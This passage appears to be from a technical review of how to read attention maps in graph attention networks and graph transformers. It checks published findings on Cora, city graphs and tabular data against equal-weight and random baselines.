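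The band beside the diagonal depends on the order in which the file lists the nodes. For the path graph in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, the equal-weight map becomes:

| | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **2** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Every cell directly beside the diagonal is now zero, although the graph and the weights are the same as before. Only the self-weights stay on the diagonal, because a node's row and column always move together. Sorting the papers in Cora by subject instead gathers the nonzero cells of a GAT's map into blocks along the diagonal, because these papers mostly cite others on the same subject.

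*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) notes that weight in the early layers of language models often concentrates near the diagonal. Because position carries meaning in text, this pattern does show that words attend to nearby words. *Attention Mechanisms Perspective* (2025) studies language models that read a graph as a written list. Its heat maps contain a bright line parallel to the main diagonal, which means that each node attends to the node a fixed number of places away in the list. The study suggests that the model may be learning spatial patterns or dependencies along paths, but the line alone doesn't establish this. Writing out the same graph in a different order would show whether the line follows the graph or the list.

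### The colour scale

The average paper in Cora has about 3.9 neighbours. If a GAT weights these neighbours and the self-loop equally, each gets about 1/4.9, or 0.20. Under global attention, equal weighting gives each of the 2,708 papers about 0.0004. The GAT's diagonal is then about 550 times as bright as the hybrid's, even though neither model has learned anything.

If both maps use one colour scale with 256 shades from 0 to 0.20, the equal global weight is about half a shade above black. Learned differences can also disappear, because a node that gives one source ten times the equal share gives it only 0.004, about five shades above black. Giving each map its own scale instead stretches tiny differences between global weights to full contrast. It is better to divide every weight by its baseline before drawing the map, so that 1 means an equal share in both models and 10 means ten times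 that share.

Image resolution also makes the diagonal stand out. In a figure 500 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 29 cells of Cora's attention matrix. A pixel on the diagonal covers about five self-weights, whereas a pixel elsewhere rarely covers more than one edge. If the plotting software averages the cells within each pixel, the neighbours fade and the self-loops remain visible.

### How far trained GATs depart from equal weights

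Training could still change the brightness of the permitted cells, but on citation graphs it has little effect. Li, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Characterization of Attentions in Graph Neural Networks*, trained the original GAT on Cora 100 times. The average weight on the self-loop was 0.275 in both layers. The largest difference between any two weights in a neighbourhood averaged 0.006 in the first layer and 0.007 in the second.

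The diagonal of a GAT trained on Cora is almost exactly what equal weights would give, so its average self-weight of 0.275 is little evidence of a learned preference. It exceeds 0.20 because that figure applies to a node with the average number of neighbours, and many papers in Cora have fewer, which raises the average share. A node's self-weight also cannot differ from its equal share by more than the largest difference between any two weights in its neighbourhood, so equal weights would put the average within about 0.007 of 0.275.

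Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2018), in *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks*, had found the same tendency on Cora and Citeseer, even for nodes with many neighbours. They measured it with a discrepancy score:

$$d_i=\frac{\sum_j |M_{ij}-U_{ij}|}{\text{degree of } i}$$

Here $U_{ij}$ is the weight each permitted source would get if attention were split equally. If node 3 of the path graph gives nodes 2, 3 and 4 weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, its score is about 0.25, while equal weights score 0. Shanthamallu and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards uneven weights, and the scores rose. An uneven GAT map can therefore also reflect the researchers' choice of training objective.

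The result depends on the data. On a set of 24 graphs of interacting proteins, Li and colleagues found that different heads concentrated on different neighbours and that attention became sharper in deeper layers. The average self-weight changed little between layers, so the sharpening did not come from greater self-attention. On the same graphs, Veličković and colleagues obtained an F1 score (a measure of accuracy in which 1 is perfect) of 0.973 with learned attention and 0.934 with equal weights in the same architecture.

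Li and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use attention statistics to identify which dataset a small graph came from, with 97.4 percent accuracy. Architectures must therefore be compared on the same graphs, because a GAT map from Cora and a hybrid map from a protein dataset would differ for reasons unrelated to global attention.

*Graph Attention Retrospective* (2022) offers a partial explanation for near-equal weights. It analyses random graphs with two classes of nodes, where each node's features are its class average plus noise. If the class averages are far apart compared with the noise, attention can give almost all the weight to neighbours in the more useful class. But a linear classifier that ignores the graph then already classifies every node correctly. If the gap is no more than a constant multiple of the noise, almost every node gives at least nine tenths of its neighbours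 in each class a weight within a constant factor of an equal share. The theorem therefore rules out strong selection among most neighbours but permits moderate differences.

Feature noise also matters on real graphs. *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (2024) varied the distance between class averages on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, and found that its own attention rule outperformed a graph convolutional network most clearly when the features had little noise.

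### Static attention

The original GAT has a further limit, which affects the columns of its map. Brody, Alon and Yahav, in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, call it static attention. Their proof starts by splitting the learned vector $\mathbf a$ into a part for the receiving node and a part for the source:

$$e_{ij}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(r_i+s_j),\qquad r_i=\mathbf a_1^T Wh_i,\qquad s_j=\mathbf a_2^T Wh_j$$

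The LeakyReLU and the softmax both preserve order, so the permitted source with the largest $s_j$ receives the largest weight whatever the value of $r_i$. Each head therefore has one ranking of all the nodes in the graph, and each row follows that ranking within its neighbourhood. The receiving node can affect only how uneven the weights in its row are.

Suppose that $s_2$ is larger than $s_3$ in one head. Nodes 2 and 3 then both give node 2 more weight than node 3, so two linked nodes can never each give themselves more weight than they give the other in the same head. If every node in a graph has a neighbour, the diagonal cell therefore cannot be the brightest in every row of a map from an original GAT head. The diagonal stands out because its cells form a line, while the other cells are scattered.

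Brody and colleagues illustrated the limit with a graph in which each of ten receiving nodes could attend to the same ten sources. All ten receiving nodes gave most of their weight to the same source. In a second test, each receiving node had to find the one source with a matching letter and copy its number. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training data.

Their alternative, GATv2, applies the vector $\mathbf a$ after the LeakyReLU instead of before it:

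$$e_{ij}=\mathbf a^T\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(W[h_i\,\|\,h_j])$$

In GATv2, the ranking of attended nodes can differ between receiving nodes, and the model solved the matching task perfectly with one head. The dot-product attention of transformers also allows rankings to differ. An original GAT and the global attention of a hybrid therefore differ in both the permitted cells and the scoring rule. If the rows look more varied in the hybrid, the scoring rule may be the reason.

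### What a dim diagonal can mean

A low self-weight does not necessarily show that a node's neighbours are useful. Mustafa and Burkholz (2024) tested this in *GATE* on tasks where the correct behaviour was known. In one, they kept Cora's edges, gave the papers random labels, and supplied each paper's own label as its feature. The neighbours contained no useful information, so the ideal self-weight was 1.

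With one GATv2 layer, the model almost reached the ideal weights and classified 99.8 percent of test papers correctly. With two layers, it kept mixing in the neighbours' features and scored 52.8 percent, and with five layers, it scored 32.1 percent.

Mustafa and Burkholz trace the failure to how such networks train. A change in the attention parameters that lowers node $i$'s weight on node $j$, relative to $i$'s weight on itself, tends to raise $j$'s weight on $i$. Making both weights negligible requires large attention parameters. But gradient descent ties the size of these parameters to that of the weights in neighbouring layers, and the attention parameters become harder to change as they grow. A single-layer model does not have this constraint.

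Their own model, GATE, scores self-loops and neighbours with separate vectors, and it reached 99.9 percent on the same task with both two and five layers. On roman-empire, a real benchmark where linked nodes mostly belong to different classes, most of GATE's self-weights approached 1 and it scored 75.6 percent, against 26.1 percent for the GAT. The brightness of the diagonal is more informative in GATE because training can readily change it. In a GAT with several layers, a dim diagonal may mean only that the model could not reduce the weight on neighbours.

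### Local and global attention on city maps

Carotti's master's thesis contains one of the most direct comparisons of a GAT with hybrids. It covers two prediction tasks on city graphs. The first is to predict the traffic speed on each road, which Carotti calculated from the speed limit, traffic lights and street layout. The second is to predict how much greenery is visible in street photographs. For this task, Carotti divided five European cities into hexagonal cells, each linked to adjacent cells, then trained the models on four of the cities and reported tests on the unseen fifth, Paris.

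Carotti trained four attention models. One used two GATv2 layers, and another used two layers of Performer, which approximates global attention. A late-fusion hybrid ran a GAT branch and a Performer branch separately and added their final outputs together. A layer-wise hybrid added the outputs of both kinds of attention together in every layer.

On traffic speed, the layer-wise hybrid was barely better than the GAT. Its average squared error was 50.0 against the GAT's 50.5 in the training cities, and 73.7 against 73.8 in two unseen cities. On greenery, both hybrids had lower errors than the GAT and the Performer in the training cities, and their predictions followed the spatial pattern more closely. Carotti analysed the attention maps on the greenery task.

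#### Agreement between heads

Carotti obtained maps from the Performer by rebuilding the table of weights from its transformed queries and keys. These maps reproduce the layer's own attention, which is not softmax attention. In the layer-wise hybrid, the heads of the GAT layers had an average correlation of about 99 percent, compared with about 31 percent in the first Performer layer and 10 percent in the second. Carotti takes this as evidence that the deeper heads specialise.

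The 99 percent figure is weaker evidence that the heads agree if the calculation included the cells that the mask sets to zero. An interior hexagon has seven permitted sources, itself and its six neighbours, so equal weights would each be 1/7. Suppose the weights of two heads vary independently around 1/7, with a standard deviation of 10 percent of that value. Over a full row of a large map, including the zeros, their correlation is still about $1/(1+0.1^2)$, or 99 percent. Heads that stay close to equal weights can therefore produce the observed figure without having learned the same preferences.

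Carotti combined two heads by averaging their maps if their correlation was at least 0.5, and otherwise by taking the larger of the two weights in each cell. Taking the larger weight keeps a strong weight that appears in only one head, but the rows then sum to more than 1 and need rescaling. For example, if the heads have weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, the combined weights are 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 before rescaling and 0.43, 0.14, 0.43 after. Rescaling therefore lowers the middle source's weight to 0.14, although it was 0.2 in both heads.

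For the layer-wise hybrid, Carotti combined the heads of each kind, then merged the GAT and Performer maps by the same rule, and then multiplied the resulting maps across layers. The merging rule treats the two branches equally, regardless of how large their outputs are.

#### Hop-distance profiles

A hop-distance profile shows the amount of attention, or the number of strongest links, at each hop distance. For every node, Carotti kept the 25 sources with the largest weights in the combined map and counted how many were at each distance.

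The GAT's profile had three steps, at distances of 0, 1 and 2, which Carotti attributes to the model's two layers. The heights of the steps follow from the hexagonal grid. Away from the city's edge and any gaps in the grid, one cell lies at distance 0, six at distance 1 and twelve at distance 2. A filter that keeps 25 cells therefore retains all 19 whatever their weights, and the profile would look the same for an untrained GAT.

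The Performer's profile was roughly bell-shaped, with a peak at a larger distance that varied between cities. This too needs a baseline. In a hexagonal grid there are $6d$ cells at distance $d$, until the edge of the city cuts the rings short. Randomly chosen pairs are therefore rarely very close together or very far apart. In a small hexagonal patch of 19 cells, for example, all ordered pairs, including each cell with itself, are distributed as follows:

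| Hop distance | Pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 84 | 23% |
| 2 | 114 | 32% |
| 3 | 96 | 27% |
| 4 | 48 | 13% |

Random selection of pairs would produce the peak at distance 2 without any attention. The peak lies further out in a larger city, so random selection would also make it vary from city to city. The Performer's profile would be evidence of a learned preference only if it differed from the profile of random pairs in the same city.

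The hybrids had a large peak at short distances and a tail of long links. Carotti considers this consistent with a combination of local and global attention, but in the layer-wise hybrid the merging rule can produce it without training. For example, in a city of 1,000 cells with nearly equal weights within each branch, each of a cell's seven permitted sources has a weight of about 0.14 in the GAT map, and every source has about 0.001 in the Performer map. Taking the maximum keeps 0.14 for those seven cells and leaves 0.001 in the rest of the row. After rescaling and multiplying two such layers, the 19 cells within two hops still have the largest weights. The list of 25 then contains those 19 and six from the rest of the city, which gives a short-range peak and a long-range tail.

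#### Berlin, Paris and the model without its global updates

Carotti also drew the two strongest links of every cell on a map of the city. In Berlin, one of the training cities, the GAT's links formed many small clusters, while the Performer's mostly led to one dominant cell. The layer-wise hybrid had both dense local links and long links to a dominant cell.

In Paris, which the models had not seen in training, the GAT and the Performer behaved as they had in Berlin, but the hybrid's two strongest links for each cell were all local. Long links appeared only when Carotti drew many more links per cell, and they connected the city's two large green areas to each other and to places in the centre. Carotti suggests that in an unfamiliar city the hybrid relies mainly on local attention and adds a few selective long-range links.

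The baseline suggests a more cautious account. When the weights are nearly equal, the strongest links in the merged map are local because each GAT row has so few permitted sources. The two-link map of Paris is therefore close to what the construction would produce without learning, while the global weights in Berlin depart from that baseline. The long links shown for Paris are also a selection. Links between green areas should count as a learned relation only if they are more common than links between random areas of the same size and distance apart. The comparison covers one training city and one unseen city, so it cannot show whether the maps differ because of familiarity or some other difference between Berlin and Paris.

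Carotti tested part of the explanation by setting all the Performer's updates in the layer-wise hybrid to zero. The prediction for Paris then had less contrast and blurrier boundaries around the parks. In the model's final vectors, cells with much greenery also became less distinct from the others.

This is evidence that the Performer layers influenced the output, but not that the long links on the map caused the sharper boundaries, because the intervention removed every global weight at once, along with the values those weights carried. It also gave the remaining layers inputs unlike those from training, which alone could blur the prediction. The comparison was visual and reported no figure for the change in error. Carotti calls the interpretability tools "descriptive rather than causal" and proposes removing only the strongest long-range links as a next step.

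### Distance in a transformer without message passing

*Generalized Graph Transformer Variational Autoencoder* (Karki, 2025) has the same problem with baselines. Its model predicts missing links in Cora and Citeseer by compressing each node into a short vector and estimating the probability of a link from the vectors of both nodes. The model uses global attention and positional encodings from the graph Laplacian but no message passing, so it is not a hybrid. However, researchers apply the same kind of distance analysis to hybrids that Karki applies to this model.

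Karki plotted average attention weight against hop distance on Cora and found nonzero weights between nodes more than ten hops apart. Karki interprets this as a sign that the model captures both local and global structure. But a global softmax gives every node a positive weight, whether or not it is relevant to the task, so even an untrained model would have nonzero weights at long distances. In the first layer, the weights were almost the same at all distances, which is the baseline expected from uniform attention.

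To summarise each head in one number, Karki defined its globality:

$$G=\frac{\sum_d d\,\bar\alpha(d)}{\sum_d \bar\alpha(d)}$$

Here $\bar\alpha(d)$ is the average weight between nodes at hop distance $d$. Karki divided the result by the graph's diameter, the largest hop distance, to obtain a value between 0 and 1. If a head attends equally to all nodes, $\bar\alpha(d)$ is the same at every distance and cancels out. The formula then returns the average of the possible distances, which is about half the diameter. A head with no preference therefore has a normalised globality of about 0.5, so this value is not a sign of balance between local and global attention.

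The formula also counts every distance equally, regardless of how many node pairs lie at that distance. The path graph has eight ordered pairs at distance 1 and only two at distance 4, yet both groups have the same influence on $G$. With equal attention between different nodes, $G$ is 2.5, although the average distance between them is 2. In a large graph, a few pairs at extreme distances can change the score considerably even if they receive almost none of the total weight.

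Average globality rose slightly from the first layer to the third and fell in the fourth. Karki interprets this as the model first gathering information broadly and then refining it within smaller neighbourhoods. The caption to the paper's heat maps describes nearly the opposite, with early layers focusing on local neighbourhoods and deeper layers on global structure. Neither interpretation is based on a comparison with untrained weights. That comparison matters because nearby nodes often have similar positional encodings, so even random query and key matrices may produce attention weights that vary with distance.

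Karki also found that some heads had high globality and others low, and concluded that they play complementary roles. The paper's tests suggest that the model gains little from this division of roles. On Cora, the model ranked a true link above a false one 92.0 percent of the time with four heads and 90.9 percent of the time with one.

### What a contrast between a GAT and a hybrid can show

An attention map that looks less local can be stronger evidence of a learned preference for neighbours when each map is compared with its own baseline, the weight neighbours would receive if attention were spread equally. For example, a GAT on Cora might give the 3.9 neighbours of an average paper a total weight of 0.80, while one global head of a hybrid gives them 0.05. Equal weights would give them 0.80 in the GAT but only 0.0014 in the hybrid. The GAT therefore matches its baseline, while the hybrid's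 head gives neighbours about 35 times their equal share. Training may not be the cause, because a built-in distance bias, like the one in a model by El and colleagues, can also favour nearby nodes. An untrained copy of the hybrid with the same encodings and biases would show how much of the preference comes from the architecture.

The same correction works for hop-distance profiles. In the 19-cell patch, a head that places 40 percent of its weight at distance 3 gives that distance about 1.5 times its baseline share of 27 percent. If this ratio recurs across cities and training runs, it can support a claim that the head attends more to a certain range. The raw profile cannot support that claim because it also depends on the shape of the graph.

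If the hybrid contains a GAT branch, that branch is more directly comparable to the separate GAT. Both use the same mask, so their maps have the same permitted cells and the same equal-weight baseline. If they also use the same scoring rule, a consistent difference between their local maps would suggest that adding global attention changed what the local heads learned. The local heads might, for example, become more selective because the global branch already supplies a general average. Agreement between the maps would suggest that the global branch added a second source of information without much effect on what the local heads learned.

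A difference in accuracy between the two models needs separate controls. Carotti's layer-wise hybrid had feed-forward blocks, which process each node separately, and the GAT had none. Carotti also used vectors of 64 numbers per node in the GAT and 32 in the hybrid, to keep the total number of parameters similar. The hybrid's better predictions of greenery could therefore come partly from the feed-forward blocks, which do not appear in any attention map.

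## Comparing attention with a known graph

A researcher can also check an attention map against a graph whose edges are known. If the model has learned real relations, the node pairs with large attention weights should resemble the edges of that graph. The meaning of a match or mismatch depends on which graph the researcher chooses and whether the model could have learned its edges.

### Three graphs to compare with

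The input graph is the one in the data file, such as Cora's citation graph. The generating graph describes how the data arose, with an edge wherever one node directly affects another. The third graph connects the pairs of nodes between which information must pass for the model to do the task correctly.

These graphs can differ even in a small example. Suppose the input graph is the path 1–2–3–4–5 and each node's feature is a number. Node 3's number is node 1's plus noise, node 5's is node 3's plus noise, and the other numbers are independent. The generating graph then has the edges 1–3 and 3–5. The task is to determine whether each node's number is smaller than node 5's.

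A model that solves this task by attention needs weight on the diagonal and in column 5. Of the four off-diagonal cells in that column, only one corresponds to an edge of the input graph (4–5) and only one to an edge of the generating graph (3–5). The map therefore appears wrong when compared with either graph, even though it shows the weights the task needs.

### Four kinds of attention on seven graphs

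The input graph is usually the only one available for real data. El and colleagues compared attention maps with it in a study that El and colleagues presented at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference. They trained four versions of one transformer that differ only in how nodes weight each other:

- fixed weights on neighbours, as in a GCN
- learned weights on neighbours, as in a GAT
- learned weights on all nodes, with a bias of 1 divided by the hop distance
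- learned weights on all nodes, without a bias

None of these is a hybrid, because none has a separate message-passing branch, but the two global versions use the same kind of attention as hybrids.

The seven datasets were the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, two networks of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel), and the university web pages of Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin. The models had one or two layers and, where the weights were learned, one or two heads. El and colleagues averaged the heads and multiplied the layers to get one map per model. They then turned the map into a graph by keeping every cell above a threshold, which they chose to give roughly as many edges as the input graph had.

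They scored the result with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of kept cells that are true edges) and recall (the share of true edges kept). The table gives the range over the four combinations of layers and heads. All values are percentages, and the chance level is calculated from the paper's node and edge counts.

| Dataset | Edges within a class | Chance F1 | F1, no bias | F1, distance bias | Accuracy, no bias | Accuracy, distance bias |
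|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81 | 0.14 | 0.13–0.38 | 37–62 | 69 | 84–87 |
| Citeseer | 74 | 0.08 | 0.13–0.69 | 28–42 | 69 | 74–75 |
| Chameleon | 24 | 0.70 | 0.39–1.24 | 28–59 | 49–50 | 57–63 |
| Squirrel | 22 | 0.80 | 0.07–0.51 | 49–86 | 35–36 | 40–44 |
| Cornell | 13 | 0.89 | 0.21–1.25 | 44–61 | 69–72 | 62–67 |
| Texas | 11 | 0.97 | 0.61–3.69 | 45–58 | 75–79 | 73–78 |
| Wisconsin | 20 | 0.82 | 0.95–1.48 | 41–59 | 80–81 | 76–80 |

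El and colleagues conclude that unbiased global attention does not reflect the input graph, and that attention with a distance bias partly recovers it.

#### The chance level

If a thresholded map has as many edges as the input graph but places them at random, its precision, recall and F1 all equal, on average, the graph's density, which is the share of cells that are edges. Cora's adjacency matrix has about 7.3 million cells, of which 10,556 are nonzero (two for each linked pair), so its density is 0.14 percent. A random map would therefore get about 15 of its 10,556 cells right. The F1 scores on Cora correspond to between 14 and 40 correct cells.

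The threshold adds some uncertainty. El and colleagues searched for it in steps of 0.001, but if attention on Cora were spread evenly, each node would receive only 0.00037. The lowest threshold above zero is 2.7 times that share, so the resulting map may not have close to the intended number of edges. A map with very few edges would score near zero by chance, and a map with every cell filled would score 0.29 percent. Most of the scores on Cora lie within that range or just above it.

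Column patterns make comparison with chance even less reliable. The best score without a bias, 3.69 percent on Texas, corresponds to 12 correct cells out of 325. Texas has 183 nodes, so 325 cells fill fewer than two columns. Two bright columns could supply the 12 correct cells if each belonged to a node with six links, even if no node attended selectively to its own neighbours.

#### What recovery could mean without the graph

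According to the paper's equations, the unbiased global model does not take the graph as input. Replacing all of Cora's citations with random links would therefore produce exactly the same attention map after training, as long as the words, labels and starting weights stayed the same.

The mismatch is therefore not evidence that the citations were unhelpful to the model. They clearly help on Cora, where models with access to them were 15 to 18 percentage points more accurate than models without.

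Such a model could still recover some edges indirectly, because linked papers tend to share words and subjects. But attention can follow subject closely and still have a very low F1. If the thresholded map placed its edges at random, but only between Cora papers on the same subject, and the seven subjects were equal in size, F1 would be only about 0.8 percent.

A second measure can reveal a weaker preference. It is the average weight on non-neighbours divided by the average weight on neighbours, and El and colleagues count the node itself as a neighbour. A ratio of 1 means no preference. For unbiased attention, the ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.28 across all datasets and models. On Citeseer it was 0.55 to 0.84 across the four models, so neighbours received 1.2 to 1.8 times as much weight as other nodes, on average. Shared words could explain this, but so could some extra weight on the node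 itself.

#### How much the distance bias explains

A distance bias gives the model the graph, and this bias alone can make the attention map reproduce it. If all learned scores are equal, each cell's weight is proportional to $e^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the hop distance. This factor is 2.72 for neighbours, 1.65 at two hops and 1.40 at three. On the path graph, a single threshold then separates all the neighbours from the more distant nodes, so F1 is 100 percent without any learning.

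That result assumes a low bias on the diagonal. The hop distance from a node to itself is 0, so the formula gives 1/0, which is undefined, and the paper does not give the value used in its place. The choice matters a great deal, as the row of node 1 shows:

| Bias on the diagonal | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
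| 5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With a bias of 5, the five diagonal cells are the brightest in the map. The path graph has eight edge cells, so if the threshold keeps eight cells, at most three of them can be edges. F1 is then no higher than 38 percent, even though the bias still ranks neighbours above all other nodes. On Cornell, a full diagonal would take 183 of the 298 places. Readers therefore need to know the code's diagonal value and whether the comparison skips the diagonal to interpret an F1 score.

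The bias determines the order of the cells but does not explain how much they differ. If the learned scores are equal, the printed formula should give a non-neighbour at least 0.37 times the weight of a neighbour, but El and colleagues report ratios of 0.01 or less in the one-layer models. A large diagonal value could lower the ratio, because self-weight counts as weight on neighbours, but it would not raise the weights of the actual neighbours.

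Something else must have concentrated attention on them. Scores learned from the words could have contributed, but attention without the bias showed no comparable preference on the same words. The implementation may also use a stronger bias than the formula specifies. Comparing the trained model with an untrained copy that has the same bias would show how much of the F1 score comes from training.

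Most attention can go to non-neighbours even when the ratio is close to zero. On Cora, a node can attend to about 4.9 nodes in its neighbourhood, counting itself, and 2,703 outside it. At a ratio of 0.005, which rounds to 0.00 or 0.01, non-neighbours would together receive 73 percent of the weight.

#### Heads, layers and diagonals

Two heads usually gave higher F1 scores than one, which El and colleagues attribute to averaging out noise. In the models with a distance bias, both heads share the same bias but have different learned scores. Averaging the heads keeps the bias and weakens the differences between their learned scores, so a higher F1 may only mean that the averaged map is closer to the built-in bias.

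With the bias, two-layer models had lower F1 than one-layer models in every comparison except the single-head models on Citeseer. El and colleagues see this as a sign of more complex information flow in deeper models. They also found bright diagonals in the attention maps, especially with two layers, and suggest that these models rely mainly on each node's own features.

Multiplying the layers' attention matrices can produce both a bright diagonal and a mismatch with the input graph. Suppose that in both layers, every node in the path graph splits its attention equally between its neighbours and gives none to itself. Node 3's row in the product is then 0.25, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.25. Half the weight is on node 3 itself, because information can go to a neighbour and come back. None is on its neighbours, so the product no longer matches the input graph. Looking at the separate layers would show whether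 the self-weight was there before the multiplication.

#### Similar accuracy, different maps

Without a bias, the thresholded maps had vertical lines instead of diagonals. El and colleagues call the nodes at these lines "reference nodes" and suggest that the model classifies other nodes by comparison with these. They argue that models with similar accuracy can therefore use different algorithms.

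The accuracies are similar on only some graphs. On Chameleon, the biased models were 8 to 13 percentage points better than the unbiased ones. On the three university graphs, the gap was smaller or favoured unbiased attention, but the test sets were small. Those for Cornell and Texas had about 55 pages each, so one page changes the accuracy by almost 2 points. The maps also differ because of the architectures, since only one model has a term that favours nearby nodes. Showing that the algorithms differ would require changing the reference nodes or the neighbours and finding that the two models respond differently.

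### A mismatch as evidence of learning in SGFormer

El and colleagues took a mismatch between the attention maps and the input graph to mean that the model had not recovered the graph. Wu and colleagues also found that the attention maps of their hybrid, SGFormer, were "quite different from the input graphs", but they took this to mean that global attention had captured patterns that help prediction.

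A random map would also differ from the input graph, so the difference alone cannot support this inference. In SGFormer, only the GCN branch receives the edges, so the attention map is likely to differ from the input graph even before training.

Wu and colleagues also describe sharp lines in the maps as hub-like nodes that strongly influence others. But the formula that makes SGFormer's diagonal bright also keeps attention between different nodes very weak. Because the model scales the query and key matrices each to a Frobenius norm of 1, a node's weights on all other nodes sum to at most $1/\sqrt N$ before the final rescaling. For Cora this limit is 0.019, and for a node with a query of typical length it is about 0.0004. Lines between different nodes can look sharp only if the figure stretches the color scale for weak weights or leaves out the diagonal.

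SGFormer outperformed a GCN, for example with 37.9 percent accuracy against 30.1 percent on Actor, a network of film actors. But an attention branch that assigns nearly all of each node's weight to the node itself behaves much like a network that processes every node separately. On graphs where neighbours often belong to different classes, such a branch could improve accuracy without any useful exchange between distant nodes. Retraining with the weights between different nodes set to zero would test whether the gain depends on that exchange. A drop in accuracy would be some evidence that the attention patterns are informative.

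### Recovering the graph that generated the data

For real data, the generating graph is usually unknown. In *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* (2025, revised 2026), Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues generated tables of data from graphs they chose. Each node is a column of the table, such as age or blood pressure in a medical dataset. The model predicts one column, the target, from the others.

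An edge means that two columns remain statistically dependent when all the others are known. In the graph $x_0$–$x_1$–$x_2$, for example, $x_0$ can help predict $x_2$, but it adds nothing once $x_1$ is known. The ideal graph therefore has no edge between $x_0$ and $x_2$, even though they are correlated.

Each table had ten columns. For three of the datasets, Dubbeldam and colleagues drew a random graph and then sampled from a multivariate normal distribution whose dependencies matched the graph, so all relations were linear. For the other three, they used structural causal models, in which each column is a nonlinear function of its parent columns plus noise. They then converted the directed causal graph into an undirected one by linking columns that share a child or a hidden source.

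#### From attention weights to edges

Dubbeldam and colleagues tested FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables, and three graph networks that learn weights between columns: FiGNN, INCE and T2G-Former. All four could connect any two columns. For FT-Transformer, they averaged the attention maps over test samples, heads and layers. Averaging over samples is valid here because every sample has the same columns.

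They then set the diagonal to zero and divided each row by its largest remaining value, so that a row could have several strong edges, which a softmax does not allow. But this rescaling also removes the difference between strong and weak rows. If a node's attention is correctly concentrated on itself, with a weight of 0.91 there and 0.01 on each of the nine other nodes, all nine weights become 1 and the node appears to have nine strong edges.

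The score was the AUROC for separating true edges from pairs without an edge. Rescaling does not change the order within a row, so it could lower the score but could hardly hide a consistently correct ranking. The table shows the range of average scores with 1,000 to 4,000 training samples. BDgraph, in the last column, is a statistical method that estimates the graph directly.

| Dataset | FT-Transformer | FiGNN | INCE | T2G-Former | BDgraph |
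|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal 0 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.41 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Normal 1 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Normal 2 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Causal 0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.58–0.67 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.59–0.61 |
| Causal 1 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.44–0.55 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Causal 2 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.47–0.53 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.65–0.67 |

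Dubbeldam and colleagues conclude that the four deep learning models recover edges at close to chance level, and that researchers should not use the models' learned weights to interpret relations between columns. Training on up to 100,000 samples in two of the datasets gave similar results. BDgraph's high scores on the normal data show that the samples contained enough information to find the graph.

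Averaging over datasets hides some consistent departures from chance. FT-Transformer scored well above 0.5 on one causal dataset, where it beat BDgraph, and well below 0.5 on another. Both results were stable across sample sizes, so its attention weights do not look random. They seem to follow a pattern that agrees with the generating graph on the first dataset and conflicts with it on the second.

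FiGNN's scores need separate caution because the model has no node for the target, and Dubbeldam and colleagues filled the missing row and column with zeros. Every edge of the target therefore counts as missed, which lowers the score if the target has more edges than the average column.

#### The target needs only part of the graph

The models learned to predict one column, which requires far less than the full graph. Once the target's neighbours are known, the other columns add no information about it. In the normal datasets, each pair of columns had a 26.7 percent chance of an edge, so a graph had about 12 edges on average, of which 2.4 involved the target. A model could make the best possible prediction while ignoring the other four fifths of the edges.

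FT-Transformer computes its prediction from the target's position, so in the last layer only the target's row of attention weights can affect the output. Averaging the full maps gives the other nine rows as much importance as the target's. Scoring only the target's row would be a fairer test of whether attention captures the relations needed for the task.

The full-map score can miss much of what a model has learned. On the first normal dataset with 4,000 samples, FT-Transformer predicted 79.8 percent of the target's variance ($R^2$ = 0.798), almost as much as BDgraph (0.799), whose linear model suits these data. Yet FT-Transformer's AUROC for edges was 0.49. The relations it used for prediction were either not in the attention weights or not visible in their average.

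#### Imposing the true graph

Dubbeldam and colleagues also trained the models with a mask that allowed only true edges. This usually improved prediction, especially when there was little data. On the first causal dataset with 1,000 samples, $R^2$ rose from 0.61 to 0.70 for T2G-Former and from 0.62 to 0.69 for INCE. FT-Transformer improved less, from 0.69 to 0.70, and FiGNN got slightly worse. With 4,000 samples, T2G-Former's gain shrank to about 0.01 and FT-Transformer's almost disappeared.

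The experiment supports the claim that a correct mask helps when samples are few, because it gives a model information that it would otherwise have to extract from them. Dubbeldam and colleagues go further and infer that models should learn the graph structure more accurately because this leads to better predictions. But a model trained without the mask need not produce a map resembling the true graph to predict well. FT-Transformer is a counterexample on the first normal dataset, where imposing the graph raised its $R^2$ by less than 0.001.

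The graphs were small, and Dubbeldam and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over heads and layers may hide some signals. They report no strong evidence that combining the maps differently would recover the graph much better.

### Attention with a known correct answer

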